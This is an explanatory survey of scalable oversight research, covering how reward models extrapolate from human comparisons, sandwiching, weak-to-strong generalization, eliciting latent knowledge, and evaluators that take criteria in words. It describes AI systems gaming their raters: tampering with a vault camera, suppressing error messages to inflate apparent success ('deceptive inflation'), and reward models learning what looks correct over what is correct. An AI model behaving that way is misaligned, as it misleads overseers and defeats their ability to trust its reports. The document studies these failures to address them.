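# Scalable oversight by extending human feedback to criteria that people have not judged

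## What does it mean to extend human feedback to criteria nobody judged?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when people can check only part of what the systems produce. Developers train current language models partly on human judgments. People compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. But a model in training produces far more text than anyone can read, and some of it is too long or too technical for its readers to judge. Developers therefore train an evaluator, a model that scores outputs, on the judgments they have, and rely on it to extrapolate to cases and criteria that people have not judged.

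Suppose a developer has paid raters to compare short answers to factual questions for clarity and accuracy. Each answer is a paragraph long, and a rater with a search engine can check one in a few minutes. The developer now wants the model to write forty-page experimental plans, and wants to score them for soundness (whether the experiment would answer its question) and honesty (whether the plan states what the model takes to be true, including about the plan's own weaknesses). Nobody has rated a plan, or rated anything for soundness or honesty. What, if anything, can the developer infer about the plans from the ratings of short answers?

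### How comparisons become scores

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect feedback on a model's outputs, fit a reward model to that feedback, and train the policy (the model that writes the outputs) to get high scores from the reward model. A reward model is an evaluator that supplies the training signal.

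Raters often compare two outputs instead of giving each a mark. There is a practical reason for this: people generally do poorly when they hand out numerical rewards directly, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe. So the developer has a pile of choices, "A over B", and needs to turn them into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

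$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

The training algorithm fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each pair, it computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 2 points higher than B, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chose A and 2.13 when the rater chose B. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all pairs, which widens the gap between scores where raters agreed and keeps it small where they split.

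The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its result, and no particular score means "good enough". The fitted model also returns a score for any text. It scores a forty-page plan on the same scale as a short answer, and nothing in the score shows that raters never compared two plans. If the raters picked the better answer without recording clarity and accuracy separately, the score also blends the two in proportions that nobody recorded.

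The developer can use the scores without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer can also use the scores to train the policy. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the above-average outputs more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts far from a reference copy. In both uses the reward model replaces the raters, and its scores remain, as Yang and colleagues put it, proxies for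 the intended objective.

### Three gaps

Three gaps separate the short answers from the plans, and they are not equally wide.

Quantity is the mildest. The raters compared, say, ten thousand pairs of short answers, and the developer needs scores for ten million more answers to the same sort of question. Machine learning does this routinely, and the developer can test it by holding back a few hundred of the raters' comparisons and counting how often the reward model agrees with them. Leike and colleagues list it among the advantages of reward modelling that the user need not give feedback on every interaction. (The condition "same sort" is easy to break, though. A policy that trains on the scores starts to write answers unlike the ones the raters compared.)

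Harder cases apply the same criterion to different material. Accuracy means the same thing in a forty-page plan, but the plan's claims are technical and depend on one another, and nobody can look them all up in a few minutes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "easy-to-hard generalisation" for the setting where easy examples have reliable labels and hard ones have none.

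Feedback can also be extended to different criteria. In the example, clarity and accuracy are the judged criteria. Soundness and honesty are the target criteria, which the evaluator must apply without trustworthy feedback from raters. A plan can be clear and accurate in every sentence but unsound because it lacks a control condition or measures the wrong quantity. It can also be accurate but dishonest if it omits a flaw that the model would name when asked directly. Burns and colleagues define honesty as whether a model reports what it believes to be true, and truthfulness as whether the report is true.

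Feedback on a target criterion can be missing because nobody asked raters for it or because they could not have judged it, and the difference matters a great deal. Raters could easily have judged whether a plan names a control condition, but a rater who works on short factual answers probably cannot tell whether the proposed measurement would detect the effect at all. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly traces the need for scalable oversight to two causes, the cost of having people evaluate a system frequently and the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. More money solves the cost problem but does much less about the difficulty. More time may not help either. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, which are much simpler than experimental plans.

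Extrapolation saves money when raters could judge a criterion themselves, and a modest batch of fresh ratings would show whether it had worked. That check is not enough when raters cannot judge the criterion, because fresh ratings would show only whether the evaluator agrees with unreliable raters. Whether people can judge soundness depends on the plan and on who reads it. A specialist with a week to spare may judge a routine plan well. Honesty, as defined above, is harder to judge because the rater reads the text and cannot directly see what the model believes.

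### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, which gives "cannot judge" a more exact meaning. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about using AI agents to do AI safety research, but the distinction applies more widely. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

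A task is hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically wrong, not merely noisy or based on criteria that are hard to specify. People recognise a bus in a photograph although they would struggle to specify what makes it one, and they give useful feedback on prose style. Adding raters reduces the effect of noise, but it makes the majority more likely to be wrong when most raters share the same error. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because most people miss the same flaw, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A reward model that fits the raters' choices well will reproduce their bias.

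In the running example, the accuracy of a short answer is close to crisp, clarity is fuzzy but easy to supervise, and the soundness of an ambitious plan is plausibly hard to supervise. The last claim is only plausible because the argument that research judgments are hard to supervise rests partly on history. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. Physicists gave it up after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Individual physicists misjudged the question, and repeated experiments eventually corrected them. A developer who must score a plan before anyone runs it can't rely on that kind of correction.

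### Where the term comes from, and the two routes

Scalable oversight began as the problem of training a system when people have too little time to evaluate its work fully. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans offices. Its real objective is something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training episode, so training has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) describes the problem as how to make a system respect aspects of its objective that are "too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training". In this version of the problem, the user would judge correctly with enough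 time.

One remedy Amodei and colleagues propose is to show the agent its true reward on a small fraction of episodes and train a model to predict the reward on the rest. This already extrapolates from judged cases to unjudged ones when there are too many to judge them all.

Two years later, Leike and colleagues considered cases where the user cannot evaluate even one outcome without help, such as machine code, a folded protein, or the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. They proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the developer first trains an agent on a simpler task that people can judge, then uses that agent to help people judge the next, more capable agent, and repeats the process. For example, one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a second helps the user by reviewing whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them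 accurately. The method assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. It also requires a complete list of things to evaluate. Leike and colleagues warn that if the user neglects one aspect of the outcome, the new agent might optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. A developer who scores plans only for clarity and accuracy neglects soundness in this way.

By 2022 the emphasis had shifted fully from human judgment being scarce to people being less capable than the systems they judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

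A developer can address this problem in two ways. The first is to help the rater, either by breaking the task into pieces that a person can check or by having other models critique or debate the output. The second is to rely on generalisation, training the model on cases that people judge well and counting on the result to carry over to cases they do not. Leike (2024) discussed both in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and described the extreme form of the second as collecting ordinary preference feedback and hoping that the model has picked up human values from it. He expected scepticism and said he had been sceptical himself, but he wanted the experiment run.

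(The vocabulary is inconsistent here. Leike, Burns and colleagues and Bowkis and colleagues all keep "scalable oversight" for helping the rater and treat generalisation as the alternative. The 2016 sense is broad enough for both.)

A rater who gets help still judges the plan, or at least pieces of it, while generalisation relies on the evaluator's score alone. Extending feedback to unjudged criteria is a form of generalisation. Its main weakness, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that a developer who cannot evaluate performance on the true task cannot directly measure whether training on the substitute carried over to it. They are not much more hopeful about helping the rater, because some pieces will still require judgments on which experts disagree, and existing protocols have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that share the same hidden assumptions. The two routes can support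 each other, though, since assisted raters could provide labels for testing an extrapolated score.

Neither the arguments nor the experiments have yet visibly changed industry practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Ordinary RLHF, however, has always relied on generalisation from the outputs people have judged to the many more they have not.

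### Measuring progress with raters who know less

To test whether any of this works, a researcher needs a task that the raters cannot judge but whose right answers are available. Sandwiching meets both requirements through its choice of raters. Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed the idea, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight technique being tested. They cannot use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts only grade the result at the end of each round. For the experimental plans, people without research training would oversee the model, and working experimentalists would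 then grade the resulting plans.

The first trial was deliberately simple, with participants only able to chat with the model and existing answer keys replacing the experts. One group of five answered 100 specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes for each question. People working with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures omit one participant from each group who had scored far above the other four without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories). Omitting them makes sense because sandwiching requires people who lack the skill being tested, but it leaves only four people per task. The trial is good evidence that such experiments are feasible, but it provides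 little evidence about how well any oversight technique works.

Sandwiching also has a ceiling. As Leike pointed out, at some point there will be no better-informed person left to hire.

Burns and colleagues replaced the non-experts with a small language model, which makes the experiment cheap to repeat. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, errors included. They trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. The measure they introduced, performance gap recovered, is the share of the distance between baseline and ceiling that the method closes. Written as a formula, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), it is

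$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose non-specialist raters pick the sounder of two plans 60% of the time. An evaluator trained on their choices picks it 72% of the time, and the same evaluator trained on specialists' choices picks it 80% of the time. The method closes 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the performance gap recovered is 0.6. A value of 0 means the evaluator did no better than the raters, 1 means it did as well as it would have with specialists' choices, and a negative value means it did worse than the raters. The ratio doesn't show the size of the gap, so it helps to see the raw numbers too. A rise from 78% to 79.2% under a ceiling of 80% also gives 0.6.

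When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels on standard language tasks. Adding a training term that reinforces the large model's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, the task closest to scoring plans, ordinary training recovered much less, and no method they tried came near closing the gap. The method's success therefore depends on the task, and good results on sentiment or commonsense questions are weak grounds for trusting an evaluator to judge soundness.

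Calculating the denominator requires a ceiling, which can only be measured with correct labels, so every such figure comes from a task on which somebody already knew the answers. Burns and colleagues give two more reasons to be cautious about applying their results to human raters. Future models will probably represent in detail how people judge, which may make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors were for the large models in the study. Their models had also been trained on text written by people who could do these tasks, which may have made the ability unusually easy to draw out.

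## Why do the judged cases leave the other scores undetermined?

An evaluator that predicts what raters would say can fit their feedback just as well as one that has learned the criterion they were trying to apply. An example with two features shows why.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose an evaluator's score depends on only two features of an answer. The first, $c$, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second, $l$, is 1 if the answer looks correct to the rater and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

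$$s = a\,c + b\,l$$

and training has to find the weights $a$ and $b$.

The raters compare ten thousand pairs, each with one answer that is correct and looks correct and another that is wrong and looks wrong. The better answer's score is higher by $a + b$, where $a$ is the weight on being correct and $b$ is the weight on looking correct. If the raters choose the better answer 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when $a + b = 2$, and any weights with that sum fit equally well. But if a correct answer that looks wrong is paired with a wrong answer that looks correct, and nobody has judged such a pair, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's is $a - b$, which the feedback doesn't restrict at all.

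| Scoring function | Probability for the better answer, judged pairs | Probability for the correct answer, unjudged pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2c$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $c + l$ | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| $2l$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $3l - c$ | 0.88 | 0.02 |

More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because each one only measures $a + b$ again. Holding some comparisons back as a test doesn't help either, since all four functions pass it equally well. A common way to choose between equally good fits is to penalise large weights. Here that selects $c + l$, which predicts that either member of the unjudged pair is equally likely to be preferred.

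Raters' mistakes break the tie between $2c$ and $2l$, but in favor of $2l$. If the two features differ in a few of the judged pairs and the rater picks the wrong answer because it looks right, each such choice adds 2.13 to the loss of $2c$ and only 0.13 to the loss of $2l$, so training moves weight from correctness to appearance. For the forty-page experimental plans, $c$ means "the plan is sound" and $l$ means "the plan seems sound to a rater".

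### Reporting knowledge or predicting the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same ambiguity in a model that answers questions. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't predict the misleading footage.

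To extract that information, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. When people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. But when the footage is a convincing fake, the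 translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

An evaluator can score a plan's soundness by using whatever the underlying network represents about whether the measurement would detect the effect, or by predicting how a rater would react to the plan.

Training could favour either translation or simulation. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already inferred the situation. But people produced the labels, so simulating a person is the correct way to reproduce them, mistakes included. The simulator may also need less computation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since facts hidden from the camera should change an honest reporter's answers. The counterexample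 is a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a situation consistent with the footage. Its answers vary but have nothing to do with what happened, and it can still be simpler and faster than translation.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may instead learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which differs from correctness on code whose flaws the engineer would miss. They prove that a training method may produce such a simulator even when raters make no mistakes during training, provided that the raters would make mistakes elsewhere and that the method does not favor some equally capable models over others. If raters make mistakes that a model can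 learn to predict, then every "robustly capable" model, meaning one that behaves optimally by the training objective however its inputs shift, is a simulator.

These results rule out only a guarantee, which is a weaker conclusion than the word "impossibility" suggests. The first doesn't give a probability that training will find the simulator, and in real training a network's starting weights and architecture make some solutions easier to reach than others. The second assumes optimal behaviour, which real networks only approximate. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects to this kind of inference more generally, arguing that rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, so a flaw in the reward doesn't by itself show that training will build a policy to exploit it. That seems right, and an honest reporter might persist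 despite a fair number of wrong labels, but the objection gives no reason to expect training to produce an honest reporter either.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently capable model with enough information about its environment, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Correct feedback therefore does reward honesty on the cases it covers, but the difficulty is in how the model behaves on the cases it doesn't cover.

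### Raters who see only part of the process

So far the raters have mostly been right about the cases they judged. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. An assistant that installs software, for instance, may run many commands while its user sees only a log. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges by that. Standard RLHF treats the judgment as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the score it assigns to a process $x$ is, up to a constant,

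$$G_{\text{obs}}(x) = \sum_{x'} B(x' \mid o(x))\, G(x')$$

Here $o(x)$ is what the rater sees, $B(x' \mid o(x))$ is the probability the rater then gives to $x'$ having happened, and $G$ is the true value. The formula averages the value of everything the rater thinks may have happened. Training the policy on this average maximises how good the process looks to the rater.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and one that the assistant never attempted is worth 0. A rater who sees an error message scores the attempt −5. If the assistant suppresses the message, the rater sees an empty log. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that the empty log hides a failure scores the attempt −0.5, so suppressing the message gains 4.5 points on every failure. The policy makes the rater overestimate it by more than a truly optimal policy would, and so gets a higher apparent score. Lang and colleagues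 call this deceptive inflation. In their simulations with artificial raters, the policy stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

More suspicious raters cause a different problem. In a second example, the standard log is empty when an installation succeeds. A rater who suspects that an empty log means skipped work will reward the assistant for printing a long one, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. If the rater instead trusts empty logs too much, the assistant learns to skip the installation.

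They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever the best-looking policy isn't the truly optimal one, assuming that the same events always produce the same view. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer who knew what the raters believed could attribute their approval to the events they thought they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball can reward grasping instead.

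Lang, Foote and colleagues tried a version of this on their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four reported settings. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback still left some values undetermined. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the values for those two cases, and a reward model can fit it perfectly while strongly favouring suppression. The environments were tiny, and the raters were artificial, with beliefs set by the experimenters.

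That version also requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, and real raters don't think that way. Lang and Forré assume instead that people judge by features. The true value of a case $x$ and the score a rater gives it are

$$G(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\, w_i \qquad\qquad \text{feedback}(x) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, $\epsilon_i(x)$ is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $w_i$ is how much the rater values it. A human belief model consists of the list of features, the two functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and any advance restriction on the weights. The developer knows all of this and uses the feedback to find the weights.

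A reduced version of their coding example has two features, "contains a security vulnerability" and "does what it should". A rater misses the vulnerability in one working program and scores it 1, then notices the vulnerability in another and scores it −3. The belief model interprets each score using the features the rater believed the program had, so the first score gives $w_{\text{works}} = 1$ and the second gives $w_{\text{vulnerable}} + w_{\text{works}} = -3$. Therefore $w_{\text{vulnerable}} = -4$, and the first program's true value according to the rater's own values is −3.

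We can write the raters' beliefs about each judged case as a list of numbers, one per feature. By Lang and Forré's Theorem 2.11, the feedback determines the value of every possible case if each case's true features can be written as a weighted sum of those lists. If the feature weights aren't restricted in advance, this condition is also necessary. Raters can misread some cases, but their beliefs must vary enough across cases to meet the condition. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program, the weight on vulnerabilities never affects a score, so +4 fits the feedback as well as −4. An evaluator fitted to that feedback could reward insecure code.

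All this assumes that the developer knows which features the rater uses, which nobody does. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting the developer use a belief model that "covers" the rater's, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the rater's model allows. The developer could then use a much larger set of features than the rater does, as long as weighted sums of them reproduce both the rater's features and the rater's beliefs. If the larger model leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to the feedback still gives the right values. But extra features can add ambiguity, so raters may have to judge more varied cases.

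Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a large neural network's internal activations. One version of the network processes the case with full understanding, and another processes it as the rater would. The developer trains a linear function to predict the raters' scores from the second version's activations, then applies the same function to the first version's activations to score new cases.

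This looks most feasible where raters lack information but not skill. The second version can then be the same network shown only what the raters saw, and the procedure is ordinary RLHF except for what the reward model reads during training. It is much more doubtful where raters lack skill, as with the experimental plans. Lang and Forré propose prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable training checkpoint, and they call this the most precarious part of the idea. A network's activations sometimes indicate the truth while its output is false, so a prompt could change what the network writes without changing the activations that the method uses. An earlier checkpoint will have blind spots, but they may differ from the raters'. A developer could at least ask raters what they believed about each case and check whether the activations match.

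The other assumptions are demanding too. The fully informed version must represent the features that matter, including ones that no person can assess. Value must be a weighted sum of features, which fits experimental plans badly because one fatal flaw can make a plan worthless whatever its other merits. Raters must also notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time, which is plausible for missing control conditions but much less so for subtle statistical errors. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, so it is an open question whether the method tolerates moderate violations of these assumptions.

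### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to add cases in which the features don't vary together and someone knows the right answer. In the two-feature example, enough such pairs would determine $a - b$. Lang, Foote and colleagues mention a practical version, which supplements many cheap judgments with a few expensive ones made with the full view. This works if raters can judge correctly with the full view.

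Christiano and colleagues suggest that one person operate the vault and try to fool another, then supply the label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of, so the observer concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the training case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right and would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

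AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. They also consider having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts the footage best. That model might have no variable that corresponds to a diamond, in which case nobody could use it to label anything. Each improvement in the labels rules out one kind of simulator but leaves a more sophisticated one possible.

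These counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method, in which one plausible scenario where a proposal fails is enough to reject it. The same labels could still help a good deal if a developer only wants an evaluator to be more accurate than its raters. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress toward a full solution within a year, but Friedl and colleagues still had no full solution to offer in 2026.

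Prior knowledge can partly make up for missing cases. Lang and Forré describe a child whose taste in stories depends on four features, one of them scariness. The developer has her scores for only three stories, none of them scary. If children who like scary stories always dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, three scores are enough to find all four weights. But if this child likes both, the developer will infer the wrong weight for scariness, and nothing in the child's feedback will reveal the error.

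Pretraining provides a less explicit kind of prior knowledge. A pretrained network may already represent whether a claim is true, and a small amount of feedback may then be enough to connect that representation to the score. This assumes that the representation exists and that training connects the score to it more easily than to a representation of what people would say. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human judgment in detail, which could make the second assumption false. Experiments can test which criterion an evaluator has learned, but only on cases where someone can tell that the truth differs from what people would say.

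The developer can also state the criterion in words, for example by telling the evaluator to judge correctness and ignore appearance. In the two-feature example, this amounts to setting $b = 0$, which leaves $a = 2$ as the only fit. This works only if the evaluator applies the word "correct" to answers that are correct. It may not, because the network learned the word from people, who also use it for wrong answers that look right to them.

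## Can an evaluator apply a criterion it has only been given in words?

Training fixes an ordinary reward model's criterion in its parameters, so a developer who wants scores for something else has to collect new comparisons and train again. The alternative is an evaluator that takes the criterion as an input, written out as text, alongside the prompt and the response. Its score is then

$$S(P, Q, X)$$

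where $P$ is the principle, $Q$ the prompt and $X$ the response. If the developer changes $P$ from "prefer short answers" to "prefer detailed answers with examples", the same evaluator should swap its ranking of a terse answer and a long one. For the forty-page experimental plans, the developer would write "prefer the plan whose measurements could detect the effect" and collect no ratings of plans at all.

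An evaluator that can apply a criterion given only in words needs training examples under many principles. If every example shares one principle, the evaluator can ignore the principle $P$ and still fit the data. But if the same two responses appear under principles that rank them in opposite orders, the evaluator can't fit both examples using $Q$ and $X$ alone, so its score has to depend on $P$. A network could memorise a separate rule for each of two principles, but with hundreds it may be easier to use what it learned about the meaning of words in pretraining, which it could also apply to principles that never appeared in training. Training might not find this solution, but a developer can partly test whether it did by withholding some principles from training and scoring the evaluator on those.

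### Criteria as yes-or-no questions

An early version is UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built to score summaries and chatbot replies. They turned each criterion into a question for a language model, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and computed the score from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers:

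$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Zhong and colleagues built their training data without human ratings of model outputs. They used reference texts as good examples and applied fixed rules to damage them, which produced the bad examples. For coherence, they replaced one sentence of a summary with a sentence from a similar summary. For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words. Each criterion had 30,000 examples, half of them bad.

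They then tested the chatbot version on understandability, a criterion it had not been trained on, by changing the question to "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings, against 0.327 for the best earlier evaluator they compared. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The test was a success, but it covered only one new criterion, which seems close to coherence and naturalness, both of which were in the training data.

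How well an evaluator applies a new criterion depends heavily on how close that criterion is to the ones it was trained on. Zhong and colleagues also trained versions on one criterion each and applied them to others. A version trained only on the relevance of summaries correlated 0.543 with human ratings of coherence, almost the same as the version trained on coherence itself (0.546). A version trained on factual consistency correlated only 0.176. The rules for making bad examples were nearly the same for relevance and coherence, though, since the relevance rule replaced several sentences and the coherence rule replaced one.

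In *X-EVAL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test, on which UniEval did badly. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.030 on criteria for whole conversations, such as depth, likeability and flexibility, and 0.215 on criteria for single replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that UniEval had overfitted to single replies.

The evaluator X-Eval learned from human ratings on 14 criteria and was tested on 13 others. Criteria with the same name count as distinct when the kind of text differs, so an unseen criterion may share its name with one used in training. Each training instruction included a definition of its criterion. To add variety, the ratings were turned into four kinds of task: scoring a text, choosing between two texts, ranking three, and answering a yes-or-no question.

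A second round of training used the connections between criteria. For example, an unnatural reply is usually also unengaging. While the model learned to score the target criterion, Liu and colleagues gave it the human ratings of the same text on the other criteria, written as sentences. A new text has no such ratings, so X-Eval first finds the criterion whose definition is most similar to the target's, which may be one from training or another unseen one. It scores the text on that criterion, adds the result to its input as a sentence, and then scores the target.

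| Evaluator | Whole conversations, unseen criteria | Single replies, unseen criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UniEval | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| X-Eval's base model, no further training | 0.395 | 0.247 |
| X-Eval, first round of training only | 0.445 | 0.342 |
| X-Eval | 0.485 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4, given the definitions | 0.573 | 0.455 |

The numbers are average Spearman correlations with human ratings. X-Eval's base model, which had been trained to follow instructions in general, already achieved most of X-Eval's correlation on whole conversations. GPT-4 did better still without any training on these ratings. Consulting a related criterion helped only slightly on single replies, where the most similar criterion gave 0.398 and a randomly chosen one gave 0.381. Training on judged criteria therefore helped with new ones, but much of the ability to apply a new criterion came from the underlying language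 model.

### Training on 150 principles

*SALMON* (2023) introduced "instructable reward models", which take explicit instructions about what to reward. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that SALMON's developers released the policy they had trained this way, but not the reward model or its synthetic training data. SALMON's developers also did not systematically test whether the reward model could follow unfamiliar principles.

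Yu and colleagues tested whether an evaluator can apply a criterion it has only been given in words. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a response. For example, one asks for clear, concise language without jargon, and another asks for detailed responses with illustrative examples. They used 150 of the principles for training and kept the other 50 for the test.

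Four language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), rather than human raters, judged the training examples. They scored and ranked lists of responses under each principle, and an algorithm merged their rankings into one. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons. The experiment therefore tests how judgments extend to new principles, but it provides less evidence about how *human* judgments do.

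The evaluator, RewardAnything, is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family. Given a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, it writes out some reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimisation. Here the evaluator takes the policy's place and writes a group of evaluations of the same list. The reward for an evaluation is

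$$r = 0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The format part is high when the evaluation includes reasoning, covers the responses, is machine-readable, and gives scores that match its own ranking. The accuracy part compares the evaluation with the merged evaluation from the four models. It penalises a swapped pair more when the two responses are far apart in quality. If the reference scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, swapping A and B is penalised more than swapping B and C. It also gives partial credit for scores near the reference, compares the average and spread of the scores, and measures how well the rankings agree, both overall and in the top places. If both parts run from 0 to 1, a perfectly formatted evaluation with an accuracy of 0.6 receives 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.66, and one with an accuracy of 0 receives 0.15.

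On the 50 unseen principles, RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs in the same order as the reference.

| Evaluator | Pairs ranked as in the reference, % |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9 |
| Best conventional reward model tested | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3 |
| Same training, principles removed | 67.4 |
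| Same data, supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 |

Training on 150 principles raised agreement on 50 others by 10.6 points over the untrained model. This is good evidence that practice with some written criteria carries over to new ones. But a large set of principles evidently doesn't guarantee generalisation, because the training method also matters. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference evaluations, the result was 9 points worse than with no training. Yu and colleagues think that this version memorised its examples, and they liken it to SALMON's approach.

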